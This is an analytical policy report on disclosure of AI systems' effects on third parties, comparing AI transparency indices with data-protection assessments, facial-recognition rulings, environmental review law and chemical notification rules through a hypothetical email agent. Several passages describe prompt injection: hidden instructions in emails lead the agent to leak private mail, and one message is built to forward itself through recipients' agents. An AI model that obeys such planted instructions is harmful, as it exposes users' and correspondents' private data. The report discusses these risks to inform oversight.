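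One risk on the list, prompt injection, applies directly to the email agent: attackers hide instructions in text that the model reads. The card gives test results with and without safeguards. A mail company could learn from these roughly how well the defences worked in testing, but would still have to work out for itself whom a failure would expose.

Anthropic's usage policy has a section headed "Do Not Compromise Critical Infrastructure", which treats power grids and hospital networks as possible targets for malicious customers. That section doesn't cover whose servers an agent will write to in the ordinary course of its work.

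IBM tests its models for seven harms, from violence to leaking personal information, and holds back any model whose average score is below 0.8 (higher is better). An earlier Granite model's lowest score was 0.81, for leaks of personal information. This numerical commitment is more than many developers offer. But because the threshold applies to the average, a model could do badly on personal information and still pass if its other six scores were high enough.

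Nine of the 13 companies list the risks they considered, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published adequate results with the model. Twelve published results on capabilities. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to incentives, since good capability scores help sell the product while reported risks can be used in a lawsuit.

### Data, energy and water

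Developers usually describe training data by category, if they describe it at all. In Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, lists public internet data, data licensed from third parties and data generated by other models, and says it does not train on customer data. This disclosure earned Writer the point for methods of acquisition. Only IBM names the sources it licenses from, although the press has widely reported licensing deals at other companies.

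Only IBM and Writer gave figures for the energy and water used in training. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the main environmental information. Meta estimated Llama 4's emissions at 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and reported zero on a second measure that accounts for its renewable energy purchases. Google justified not disclosing by noting that the industry has no standard method for such reporting. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* says the companies share "little to no information" about environmental or societal impact.

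The EU already requires developers to record energy use in a file that authorities can request, so a company that publishes nothing may still have to tell a regulator. The index covers only the energy used in the final training run, which may be the smaller part of the total for a heavily used model. Some companies have instead published the energy use of an average prompt. If that is 0.3 watt-hours, and the email agent handles 40 messages a day for each of its 500,000 customers with one prompt per message, it would use 6 megawatt-hours a day. The mail company could calculate this from its own volumes, but an outsider could not, because no company in the index publishes detailed usage figures for its main model.

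None of the indicators covers the location of the data centres, either. A developer can score on this subject by naming its computing provider, as nine companies did, but that does not tell a town whether its own grid or reservoir will have to meet the demand. The closest item to the infrastructure that a model acts upon is the list of agent protocols it supports, which are technical standards for connecting an agent to outside tools. Nine companies disclose these protocols, which show how an agent can reach other people's systems but do not identify whose systems they are.

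### Why companies leave it out

Anthropic gave the bluntest reason when asked about the leading products that other companies have built on Claude. It replied that it could not share their usage and added, "It is unclear how this relates to AI safety." A list of these products would be among the most useful things a developer could publish for anyone trying to find out whom a model affects, because most third parties will encounter the model through another company's product. Anthropic's objection is fair if safety means preventing catastrophes, since even the largest customer-service bot is unlikely to cause one.

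Commercial secrecy is the more common defence. Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google cited trade secrets and security for some items, and said that downstream impacts were too complex to measure. The complexity argument has some merit, because a developer whose model is built into thousands of products can't observe the people who use them or are affected by them, and a made-up estimate would be worse than none. It is less persuasive for the number of monthly users of a company's own chatbot, which companies often announce when it is large.

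Because firms under similar pressures behave very differently, Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's transparency depends mostly on how much it cares about being transparent. IBM's score only partly supports this conclusion.

IBM and Writer sell to businesses, which have their own reasons to ask for documentation before they build on a model. The three highest scorers all have customers of this kind. The companies with the most computing-intensive models disclose the least about computing. They may also have the most to lose from telling rivals about those models.

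Published information can also be hard to find. For the six companies that wrote no report, the researchers ran an AI agent alongside their own search. On downstream subjects such as usage and policies, the agent found material for about nine indicators per company that the human team had missed, apparently because it was scattered over many pages. If specialists miss this much, an outside correspondent has little chance of finding out what happens to her email.

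Wan and colleagues expect the EU's mandatory summaries to improve disclosure about training data in later editions. They see no market pressure that would improve disclosure about usage and impact, and suggest that governments consider whether to intervene.

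## How specific must a data protection assessment be?

European data protection law almost certainly requires the mail company to assess its email agent before launch. The company's data protection impact assessment (DPIA) must describe what the agent will do with personal data, what could go wrong for the people concerned, and what the company will do about it. The law's text doesn't require a count of those people. The UK's regulator expects numbers, but in a 2024 decision on a chatbot it accepted an assessment that gave figures for users and only described everyone else.

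The duty comes from Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and Boardman wrote in *ICO's Snap My AI decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs* that the two versions were still nearly identical on this subject when the chatbot decision came out.

### The four parts of Article 35(7)

Article 35 of the GDPR applies to the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. If the processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, the controller must complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it starts. The Article names new technologies as a likely source of such risk. It would be hard to argue that software that reads and answers the mail of 500,000 customers, including medical letters, is low-risk.

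Article 35(7) lists what the assessment must contain. For the email agent, the four parts might look like this:

1. A systematic description of the processing and its purposes: the agent reads each incoming message, sends the text to the model developer's servers and drafts or sends a reply, to save customers time.
2. An assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate: why the agent needs the whole mailbox and not only the message it is answering.
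3. An assessment of the risks to the people the data are about: the agent may send a patient's test results to the wrong address.
4. The measures that address those risks: a customer must approve any reply that contains health information.

The third part covers the outside correspondents, because their messages contain data about them. The fourth part must also consider the interests of "other persons concerned", a phrase broad enough to include people the messages don't identify.

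The word "systematic" leaves the level of detail open. In its *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) explains that, under its guidance, a DPIA should cover the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing. Scope includes the volume and sensitivity of the data, the geographical area and the number of people affected. The guidance isn't legally binding, but the ICO judges DPIAs against it, and in practice organisations have to give quantities as well as categories.

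Unlike a FRIA, a DPIA doesn't automatically go to an authority. Article 36 requires the controller to consult the regulator before processing the data only if a high risk would remain after its protective measures.

### Snap's five assessments of one chatbot

Snap, the American company behind the messaging app Snapchat, began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023, which became My AI, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT models. Snap's first data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is dated 24 February 2023, three days before it launched My AI to paying Snapchat+ subscribers. A second version followed on 13 April, six days before Snap opened the chatbot to all its UK users.

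The regulator met Snap on 20 April, a day after the wider release, and later asked to see the data protection impact assessment. Snap declined, calling it a "live document" that it was still updating. After a formal demand and an argument over blacked-out passages, the regulator received full copies of four versions on 5 June, more than three months after the launch.

In October 2023 the regulator provisionally found all four versions inadequate. It proposed an order that would have stopped Snap from processing UK users' data for My AI until the regulator confirmed in writing that a new DPIA complied. Snap sent a fifth version on 22 November. In May 2024 the regulator accepted that version and dropped the proposed order, without ever having suspended the chatbot.

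| Item | First four versions, February to May 2023 | Fifth version, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | Unspecified | Average daily and monthly users in the UK, the EU and the world |
| People mentioned in chats | No mention recorded in the decision | Described as a group, and listed among seven risks |
| Data passed to other companies | No adequate account of how advertising used the data | Step-by-step account of what OpenAI and Microsoft receive |
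| Retention periods | Unclear for the different kinds of data | Stated for each kind, including data held by other companies |
| Sensitive data | No clear description | A list of what chats might contain, such as health, ethnicity, religion and criminal offences |
| Risk ratings | Single words, such as "probable" and "high" | Reasons for each rating, the effect of each measure, and alternatives that Snap rejected |
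| Users aged 13 to 17 | Risks "compounded", but no extra measures in the first two versions | A separate assessment, with measures for this age group |

The account of data sharing changed most. When a user asks My AI a question, Snap sends OpenAI the question, some of the user's recent messages, short summaries of earlier conversations, the user's age group and, with the user's permission, their city. A summary of Monday's chat about a new job could therefore go to OpenAI along with Friday's question about restaurants. If the user seems to want to buy something, Snap also sends the question to Microsoft, which supplies an advertisement. Microsoft also receives the chatbot's answer, the user's IP address and an identifier, which it is not allowed to use to build a profile.

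These details let a reader find specific problems. Snap keeps typed chats until the user deletes them or closes the account, but keeps technical data about each query for 180 days. A reader who knows both periods can see that the more revealing data is kept longer. The ICO considered that Snap could not assess the risks without adequately considering how long it kept the data.

The single-word ratings in the earlier versions caused a different problem. All four versions rated the remaining risk to users aged 13 to 17 as "high" and marked it "accepted". On its face, that meant Snap should have consulted the regulator before launch. Snap replied that its staff had settled on "medium" at meetings in February, but somebody had recorded the wrong word and nobody had noticed it in the later versions. The regulator found inconsistencies in Snap's account of the process but accepted the explanation,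 which a senior executive supported with a signed statement. If the form had asked for a sentence of reasoning beside each rating, someone would probably have caught the error the first time.

Some of the listed protections were no better explained. In the first four versions, Snap relied on internal policies that it said almost eliminated the risk of anyone tracking conversations, but it did not describe them. The first three versions also relied on a notice telling new users not to share confidential information. Snap later moved that instruction to a support page without explaining why in the DPIA, then restored it to the notice in December 2023.

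### Where the user figures came from

Snap's final figures were measurements from months of live use, not forecasts. The fifth version gives the share of My AI's daily users who were aged 13 to 17 in September 2023, about seven months after launch. No company could have included that number in a document written three days before release.

Snap could still have been more specific than "unspecified". It knew how many people subscribed to Snapchat+, which set an upper limit on the size of the first group of users. By the date of the second DPIA, it also had more than six weeks of real figures from those subscribers and was about to open the chatbot to everyone. The fourth version, written five weeks after the wider release, still contained no numbers and referred readers to the company's data science team.

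An estimate based on Snapchat+ subscribers would have been roughly right about the total number of My AI users but would have considerably understated the share who were children. In March 2023, about 25.5% of the UK's daily Snapchat+ subscribers were aged 13 to 17. Among daily users of My AI between 1 March and 18 April, the share was about 35.5%. An estimate of one in four would still have given the regulator a figure to compare with the outcome, and a reason to ask why teenagers were so much more likely than other subscribers to use the chatbot.

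The public still can't make the full comparison, because the regulator published the percentages but blacked out the numbers of users behind them. Readers can learn that about 13% of My AI's UK users in April 2023 were aged 13 to 17, but not whether this means thousands of children or hundreds of thousands.

People who appear only in other people's chats received less attention. Snap recognised that users would mention friends and relatives who had never chosen to deal with the chatbot, and the regulator accepted this without asking for an estimate of their number. That seems reasonable for a chatbot, where such mentions are occasional and hard to count. Leaving out the estimate would be harder to defend for the email agent, because every message it answers has a sender whose address is recorded on the mail company's servers.

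### What the regulator left open

The decision covers only whether Snap had completed an adequate DPIA by 22 November 2023 and whether it should have consulted the regulator before launch. The regulator didn't rule on whether Snap had a lawful basis for using the data or was entitled to keep chats for so long. Snap had predicted that people would be more cautious with a chatbot than with a search engine. The regulator checked that Snap had considered the question and written down an answer, but didn't decide whether the prediction was right.

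Boardman says one lesson is "Longer is better" and describes the new risk section as "padding out the analysis". That is a little unfair, since the text added in the fifth version included user numbers, retention periods and the names of two recipients. But a company could satisfy much of this test by writing a careful analysis and still reach the wrong conclusion.

The provisional findings against the first four versions never became final, because the proposed order concerned future conduct and the fifth version made it unnecessary. Boardman notes that fines or reprimands for past conduct are a separate matter. Snap ran the chatbot for nearly nine months before it had a DPIA that the regulator found adequate, and the decision imposed no penalty for the delay.

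### Who can be on a watchlist, and where

The regulator took its test for an adequate assessment from a 2019 High Court ruling on police cameras in Cardiff. A controller must exercise "reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry and consideration", and fails if its approach is demonstrably false or clearly lacking. The Court of Appeal later found the police assessment deficient in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), for a reason largely unrelated to numbers.

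Live facial recognition software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police want to find. South Wales Police used it on about 50 occasions between 2017 and 2019 and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Each watchlist held 400 to 800 people, so almost everyone scanned was of no interest to the police. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said the cameras had filmed him twice, once near a shopping street and once at a defence exhibition.

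The Court of Appeal concentrated on two gaps in the rules, which it called the "who question" and the "where question". One police document listed four categories of people who could go on a watchlist: suspects, people wanted on a warrant, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The court accepted the first three as objective. The last could cover anyone who interested the police, so it left the choice to individual officers. The DPIA didn't mention this category.

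The DPIA recorded that the police had used the cameras at all types of event, from large concerts and sports fixtures to indoor arenas. The judges objected that this described past practice without limiting where the cameras could be used in future. The DPIA didn't say, for example, that officers needed reasonable grounds to think somebody on the watchlist would be at an event.

These gaps meant that the use of the cameras was not "in accordance with the law", as Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires of any interference with private life. The DPIA had assumed the opposite, so the court held that it had failed to assess the risks properly or to include measures against them. The judges rejected the complaint that the DPIA had overlooked the public at large, because it plainly stated that the police meant to process as many faces as possible.

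### Why a rule can replace a forecast

The Court of Appeal wanted limits on what police officers could choose to do. It did not expect the police to list everyone who would walk past a camera in Cardiff on a given day, which would have been impossible. If a policy allows only suspects, people wanted by a court and missing people on the watchlist, a passer-by who is none of these knows that the police are not allowed to search for her, however many people the cameras scan. A forecast would give her only a probability, and it could turn out wrong even if no one misbehaved. If an officer puts her on the watchlist anyway, he has broken the rule, and a reviewer can find the breach by checking the list.

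Passers-by need a different rule, because the watchlist criteria don't stop the cameras from scanning them. In South Wales the system deleted the facial data of unmatched people almost instantly, before any officer could see it. The judges called this feature crucial and wanted the policy to require it, since a police force can stop doing something that its documents describe but don't require.

The judges also accepted that the law must be more precise when the intrusion is more serious. They placed live facial recognition between two older practices, keeping police intelligence records and retaining fingerprints and DNA. On this approach, the required detail depends partly on what the system does to each person, however many people it affects. Bridges had argued that the court should weigh the effect on everybody scanned, but the judges answered that a negligible effect doesn't become more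 serious because other people experience it too. They left room for a different approach when someone challenges a general policy rather than particular uses against himself, as Bridges did.

A London case shows how specific such rules can be. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, Holgate and Farbey (2026) upheld a policy the Metropolitan Police adopted in September 2024. It permits live facial recognition in only three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, in certain security operations, and where specific intelligence places a wanted or missing person at a location. A crime hotspot is an area roughly 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the rise in crime, is in the top quarter for the local police district. The force identifies hotspots using a fixed grid of hexagons, each 400 metres from corner to corner. Cameras must be in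 the hotspot or on access routes within about 300 metres of it. Officers must also submit a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) when they apply to use the cameras, and must normally announce each use in advance.

According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), these limits on why, where and against whom the police may use the system together met the standard that South Wales had failed. The policy did not have to remove all discretion.

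But a precise rule can still permit a great deal. The claimants' expert, Martin Utley, estimated that the hotspot rule would allow cameras in 85% of the police force's area, and later calculated 62%. The court refused to admit his reports because it was deciding whether the rules constrained officers' choices, not how much of London they covered. Londoners who want to know how often the police might scan their faces would probably find Utley's percentages more useful than the rule's definition of a hotspot.

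Rules about watchlists also don't protect people from false matches. One of the claimants, Shaun Thompson, was not on the list when officers stopped him near London Bridge in February 2024, under the force's earlier policy. The software had matched him to his brother. Between January and 10 September 2024, the system produced one false alert for every 33,435 faces. At that rate, scanning 500,000 faces would produce about 15 false alerts. A reviewer therefore needs an estimate of false alerts as well as the rules.

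The ruling may not settle the issue. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, and Page (2026) observes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that an appeal was planned.

Both judgments concern police powers, and private companies don't have to meet the same Article 8 test, but the reasoning still fits the email agent. The mail company can't list who will write to its customers next year, but it could bind itself to a rule that the agent never writes to anyone who hasn't written first. That would settle one question about third parties without requiring the company to estimate how many there are.

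### Purposes and recipients

A DPIA must also state the purposes of the processing, and these can be as vague as a description of people. Snap's fifth version listed a personalised experience, improvement of the service, advertising linked to the conversation, and safety and security. The regulator accepted the list, though "improvement of the service" could cover almost anything a company does with a chat. In South Wales, data protection law and the police policies required little more than a proper law enforcement purpose and a use necessary to achieve it, and the Court of Appeal decided that this left officers too much choice. A broad purpose is more informative when a company also states what it won't do, as Snap did by barring Microsoft from profiling its users.

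The GDPR is more explicit about recipients, the people and organisations that will receive the data. Articles 13 and 14 require a controller to tell people about "the recipients or categories of recipients", so the mail company might write either "OpenAI" or "providers of AI models". Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person herself, and requires the notice at that time. Article 14 applies when the data comes from another source, as it usually does for someone who is only mentioned in an email.

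In *RW v Österreichische Post AG* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided when a person can insist on the names of those who received their data. In January 2019 a man identified as RW asked the Austrian postal company who had received his data. It answered that it offered data to trading partners for marketing, and referred him to a website. It didn't describe the recipients more closely until the lawsuit, when it listed categories including advertisers, IT companies, mailing list providers, charities and political parties, but still named no specific recipients.

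RW had made his request under Article 15, which gives people a right to access data about themselves. That Article also mentions "recipients or categories of recipient", and two Austrian courts held that the company could choose which to disclose. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the choice belongs to the person who asks. RW couldn't check whether the company had passed his data only to authorised recipients, or effectively pursue his rights to correction and deletion, if all he knew was that the recipients included "IT companies". Austria's supreme court, which had referred the case, had also pointed out that almost no company would name the recipients if it could choose.

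There are two exceptions. The company may give only categories if it can't identify the recipients, in particular because they are not yet known, or if it proves that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

The ruling concerned a later request for access, not advance notice. The court contrasted Article 15 with the duty to give notice under Articles 13 and 14, and it did not hold that every notice must name every recipient. But its reasoning suggests how the right level of detail changes over time. Before launch, the mail company may know the name of its model developer but not the thousands of people to whom the agent will send customers' information, so it may be able to give only categories for them. Once the agent has sent a message, the company has the address in its records and would find it difficult to claim that the recipient is unknown.

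## How do environmental and chemical rules say who and what will be affected?

Since 1970, American agencies have had to describe the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, and since 1979, chemical makers have had to send the government estimates of volume, use and exposure. In practice, both kinds of rule produce more figures than most AI law does. They have also led to long arguments about how much to say about effects that depend on what somebody else does later, a problem AI developers share.

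### What the National Environmental Policy Act requires

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement (EIS) for "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". These actions include private projects that need federal approval, such as a new railway or a mine on federal land. The agency is responsible for the statement, even when a private company builds the project. The mail company needs no federal permit to launch its email agent, so NEPA would not apply to the launch. It could apply to a data centre that needs a federal permit.

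Most federal decisions never reach a full environmental impact statement (EIS). *NEPA Narrowed* (Dobkin, 2025) describes three levels of review. Routine work, such as putting up signs in a national park, gets almost no analysis. If the effects are unknown, as with a small visitor centre, the agency writes a shorter environmental assessment, which leads to either a finding of no significant impact or an EIS. Highways and large mines typically need an EIS.

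Schiff and Yates (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, set out the five subjects that an EIS must cover:

1. The reasonably foreseeable environmental effects.
2. Any foreseeable harm that the agency cannot avoid if the project goes ahead.
3. A reasonable range of alternatives, including doing nothing.
4. The balance between short-term use of the environment and its long-term productivity.
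5. Any federal resources that the project would commit irreversibly.

The statute sets no level of detail for any of these. An agency reviewing a road can count the houses within earshot because it knows where the road will go, but the text also seems to let it write only "nearby residents". "Reasonably foreseeable" limits how far ahead the agency must look, without requiring it to be certain. In the railway case described below, a federal appeals court said the phrase calls for "reasonable forecasting and speculation".

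Judges then check whether the agency took a "hard look" at the consequences. They can't overturn a decision merely because it is bad for the environment, so an agency that has properly studied the loss of a wetland may still decide that a new road is worth it.

Members of the public can comment before the agency decides, but they cannot veto the decision. The agency announces what it plans to study, publishes a draft and takes comments. For example, someone who lives beside a proposed road can tell the agency that it has overlooked her water well.

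Dobkin notes that early environmental impact statements often ran to fewer than ten pages. They grew as opponents learned to sue over omissions and agencies began to address every imaginable issue to survive in court. Schiff and Yates, critics of broad NEPA review, call this habit a straitjacket on the economy. A document written to satisfy a judge may not be useful to the woman with the well, whether or not they are right about the economy.

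### An 88-mile railway in Utah

The Uinta Basin in north-eastern Utah is rich in waxy crude oil but has no railway. Trucks carry the oil out over mountain roads, which limits how much producers can sell. In 2020 a coalition of seven Utah counties asked the Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railways, for permission to build an 88-mile line to the national network. Howe writes in *Supreme Court limits scope of environmental review* that the line would quadruple production at Utah's largest oil and gas fields.

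The Board held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments and published an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages in August 2021. It studied the railway's own effects at length, including damage to wetlands and disruption to land use and recreation. It gave much less space to the extra drilling at one end of the line and the extra refining at the other. Nobody had yet planned the wells, and the Board had no reliable data on which refineries would receive the oil and no power over either industry. Opponents complained that, for most wildlife, the Board had considered the effects of more drilling only within 500 feet of the track.

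The Board approved the railway that December. Eagle County, in neighbouring Colorado, and several environmental groups sued. They pointed out that more refining would mean more pollution for Gulf Coast communities that already had too much.

In August 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, largely agreed with them on this point. According to *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025), the court reasoned that the Board could refuse the railway if the environmental harm outweighed the benefits. The railway's undisputed purpose was more oil, and refusing it would prevent the extra drilling and refining. The Board therefore had to examine those effects, even though it couldn't regulate an oil well.

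The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 29 May 2025 by eight votes to none. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of the justices, held that an agency must study the project in front of it but need not study other projects that are separate in time or place. This applies even if the agency can foresee those projects, or if they would never happen without the one it is approving. According to the Surface Transportation Board's *U.S. Supreme Court Rules in Favor of the STB* (2025), the Court thought the question was "not close".

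Distance alone doesn't excuse an agency from considering a project's effects. Kavanaugh gave the examples of run-off that harms fish many miles downstream and emissions that predictably drift into other areas. Both may belong in the environmental impact statement (EIS) because they come from the project itself.

The ruling also covers how specific an EIS must be. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) quotes its instruction that courts not micromanage an agency's choices about the "length, content, and level of detail" of its statement, so long as they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". Even if a statement falls short, Schiff and Yates explain, a court shouldn't cancel the approval unless the missing information might have changed the agency's decision. A Gulf Coast resident who thinks the Board should have estimated how many people live near the refineries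 would now have very little chance of winning in court.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, reached the same result for a narrower reason. A railway is a common carrier, so it must take lawful freight from any customer, including oil. The Board therefore had no power to reject the line over what its trains would carry, so a longer study of the oil's effects couldn't have changed its decision. Her reasoning is close to the materiality test from financial reporting.

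### Objections to the ruling

A foreseeable act by someone else doesn't normally end a person's legal responsibility. Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* gives the example of a landlord who refuses to fix a tenant's lock and may be liable for the burglary that follows. An EIS only requires an agency to write about an effect, not to pay for it, so one would expect NEPA to cover more effects than the law of damages does.

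The boundary between projects is also less clear than it sounds. The Court accepted that closely related projects can count as one, and cited an earlier case about a ski resort. But the houses expected to follow the resort would have stood on private land under state and local control, which makes them seem very similar to the oil wells.

The Department of the Interior first used the ruling within about a week, when it approved an expansion of the Bull Mountains coal mine in Montana in June 2025. Coal is mainly burned, but the department said in its environmental impact statement that it didn't have to analyse the effects of burning the coal because it had no control over that.

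Congress has since voted to change NEPA itself. National Law Review's *Senate Permitting Bill Would Reshape Environmental Permitting And Reviews* (2026) reports that the bill, as introduced in September, would restrict the lead agency to considering foreseeable effects within its jurisdiction. Contractor's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) says it would set public comment periods at 45 to 60 days. The Senate revised some of the NEPA provisions and passed the bill 62 to 33 on 19 November, according to Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026). The House passed it on 1 December and sent it to President Trump, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026).

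### Is a model developer like a railway?

An AI developer could borrow Kavanaugh's argument by comparing its model to the railway, and the products that other companies build on the model to the drilling and refining. The developer would then describe the effects of the model and leave the mail company to describe the effects of its email agent.

This argument has some merit. A developer can't tell which of its thousands of customers will build a product that reads medical letters, just as the Board couldn't tell which refineries would receive the oil. A statement covering every possible product would be very long and mostly guesswork.

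But a developer has far more control than a railway. A company that sells access to a model chooses its customers, sets conditions on use and can cut off anyone who breaks them. Information about a customer's product could therefore change what the developer does, so on Sotomayor's reasoning it would belong in the disclosure. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are more like the railway because the developer can't stop a later use. But the developer still decides whether to release the model, and the D.C. Circuit thought a similar power was enough to require the Board to consider downstream effects.

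All eight justices also assumed that other authorities would review the wells and refineries. Kranz and Perls doubt this, because most federal environmental laws deal with one source and one pollutant at a time. The assumption is even weaker for the email agent, which normally doesn't need approval from any outside authority.

It is also hard to separate the model from the product. An oil well and a railway are separate installations with different owners and permits, but the email agent relies on the model to write every reply, often on the developer's own servers. If the model follows a hidden instruction and the agent sends a customer's private emails to a stranger, the harm looks much more like run-off reaching a distant river than like a new oil well. It would be reasonable to expect the developer to disclose the fault and the kinds of people it could expose, and the email company to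 estimate how many of them there are.

*Seven County* concerns how far judges may second-guess an agency. Agencies may still study more than the minimum, and the Court didn't hold that a narrow environmental impact statement is a good one.

### Bacteria that could leave the field

Engineered bacteria, unlike a railway, might spread beyond the place where people put them. In 1983 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, approved an experiment that would have been the first planned outdoor release of such bacteria. University of California scientists had removed a gene from a common bacterium that helps frost form on leaves. They planned to spray the altered bacteria on small plots of potatoes and other crops, hoping that they would crowd out the ordinary kind and protect the plants from frost.

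The Foundation on Economic Trends, a campaign group led by Jeremy Rifkin, sued under NEPA, and a district judge blocked the experiment in May 1984. The D.C. Circuit upheld that part of his order in February 1985. It found that NIH had not adequately assessed whether it needed to prepare an EIS, according to Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985).

The judges objected to how NIH had dealt with dispersal. Its advisers had recognised that wind or insects might carry some of the bacteria off the plots, but said in little more than a sentence that few cells would travel and that conditions would limit their survival. They may well have been right, but the judges wanted to see NIH's reasons, because spreading was the main thing that made the experiment different from an ordinary crop trial. The judges didn't find that the experiment was dangerous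 or require a forecast of where each cell would land. They also lifted the district judge's wider ban on approving other releases, so NIH could assess each one separately.

Judge Skelly Wright wrote the opinion, and he had also written the 1971 ruling that Schiff and Yates blame for turning NEPA into a weapon against development. A court applying *Seven County* today would probably let NIH decide how much to write. It would be less likely to accept a statement that left out dispersal, because bacteria blowing off the plot are an effect of the experiment and not of a separate project.

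The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later took charge of such tests. A court upheld one of its permits in March 1986, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). The first authorised release took place in a California strawberry field in April 1987.

The email agent could also have a dispersal problem. A message might contain a hidden instruction to forward it to everyone in the user's address book, and the recipients' agents would then read it and do the same. The mail company couldn't predict how many mailboxes such a message would reach, but it could say whether it had tested the agent against one, what happened, and what would stop the message from spreading.

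### Estimates for a new chemical

American law on new chemicals directly requires companies to provide numbers. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must send the EPA a pre-manufacture notice at least 90 days before it first makes or imports a new chemical for commercial purposes. The table shows the notice's main items for an invented glue ingredient, with a rough equivalent for the email agent.

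| Item | Glue ingredient | Email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected volume | At most 40 tonnes in the first year, and 150 tonnes in any 12 months of the first three years | At most 4 million messages a day in the first year, and 20 million within three years |
| Uses | 70% in flooring, 30% in shoes | Share of accounts held by households, small businesses and clinics |
| The company's own sites | One named plant, where 12 workers handle the chemical for four hours a day | Named data centres, and the number of staff who can read messages |
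| Releases | 2 kg a day in waste water, after treatment | Estimated number of replies sent to the wrong person each month |
| Customers' sites | About 25 factories, with 300 workers exposed | For the model's developer: how many products use the model, and roughly how many people they reach |

The company must give any of this information that is "known to or reasonably ascertainable by" it. EPA's regulations define the phrase as everything in the company's possession or control, plus everything a reasonable person in a similar position might be expected to know. A firm that has sold glue ingredients for 20 years can't write "unknown" for the number of workers in a typical shoe factory, but it doesn't have to count them. The company must also give an estimated maximum volume, so it hasn't broken the rule if it sells less than it forecast.

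The last row of the table is the most useful for AI. A chemical maker doesn't run its customers' factories and doesn't have to name them, but it must estimate how many there are, how many workers they will expose and what protection those workers will have. This rule falls somewhere between the positions of the D.C. Circuit and the Supreme Court. The maker must account for the effects of other companies' work, but in less detail than for its own.

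The same standard would make it harder for a developer to answer that it has no figures, as IBM did when questioned about use of its models for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. That answer would be acceptable only if a reasonable developer in IBM's position wouldn't have the figures either. A regulator might then ask whether a developer can avoid the duty by signing contracts that stop it from looking at how its models are used.

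Since 2016 the EPA has had to decide on every notice before production can start. It considers "reasonably foreseen" uses as well as those the company intends, and it must look separately at groups who may face greater risk, such as workers, children and pregnant women. If it has too little information to judge, it must issue an order that restricts the chemical or requires testing. It can also make a rule requiring anyone planning a significant new use to file another notice.

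A serious weakness of the notice is that the company must hand over the health and safety data it has but doesn't have to run toxicity tests before filing. A notice can therefore give careful figures for the tonnage, the number of factories and the hours of exposure, yet contain almost nothing about whether the chemical causes cancer. AI disclosures could easily have the same weakness. A reviewer can use an exact figure for messages per day to estimate how many people a fault would reach, but not how often the agent misdirects a reply. Companies can also claim much of a notice as confidential, so the public may see only part of it.

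### Uses the supplier did not expect

The EU divides this work among companies along the supply chain. Under REACH, its 2006 regulation on chemicals, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it. From ten tonnes a year, the company must also assess the substance's safety. If the substance is hazardous, the assessment must include an "exposure scenario" for each identified use, which sets out the conditions under which that use is safe. For example, the scenario for an industrial paint might allow indoor spraying for up to four hours a day, with gloves and an extractor fan.

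The supplier estimates how much of the substance a person would take in under those conditions and compares the result with a level it considers safe. It does this for workers and, where relevant, for consumers and for people exposed through air, water or food. The estimate covers one person's exposure and doesn't count the people exposed, so the same scenario can apply to five painters or 5,000.

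An identified use is one that someone in the supply chain intends, or that a customer has reported to the supplier in writing. A customer whose use falls outside the supplier's conditions can ask the supplier to assess the use and add it, which the supplier may refuse to do on health or environmental grounds. Or the customer can write its own safety assessment without telling the supplier its plans, and report the use to the European Chemicals Agency. A customer that uses less than one tonne a year can generally skip the full assessment but still has to report.

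In the email agent example, the model's developer might describe it as suitable for drafting replies that a person approves before sending. If the mail company wanted the agent to send replies unsupervised, it would have to either tell the developer or assess the risk itself and report to a regulator. The developer or the regulator would then have a record of the unusual use before it started. The EU AI Act applies this idea more narrowly. A company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties, but that wouldn't cover the email agent.

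The system depends on companies noticing that they have a new use. That is easier for a shoe factory that has to buy equipment to switch from brushing glue to spraying it than for a business that can give its AI agent a new job by typing a sentence. Reporting every such change would overwhelm a regulator, so an AI version would need an equivalent of the one-tonne threshold, perhaps based on how many outsiders the agent reaches or whether it can act without approval.

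### When a state decides for its people

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty in force since 2003, covers trade in living genetically modified organisms. Under its main procedure, called advance informed agreement, the exporter or its government must notify the importing country's authority before the first shipment of, for example, modified maize seed for planting. The notice covers the modification, the intended use, the quantity, the habitats where the organism might persist or spread, and an existing risk assessment, but not how many farmers live near the fields.

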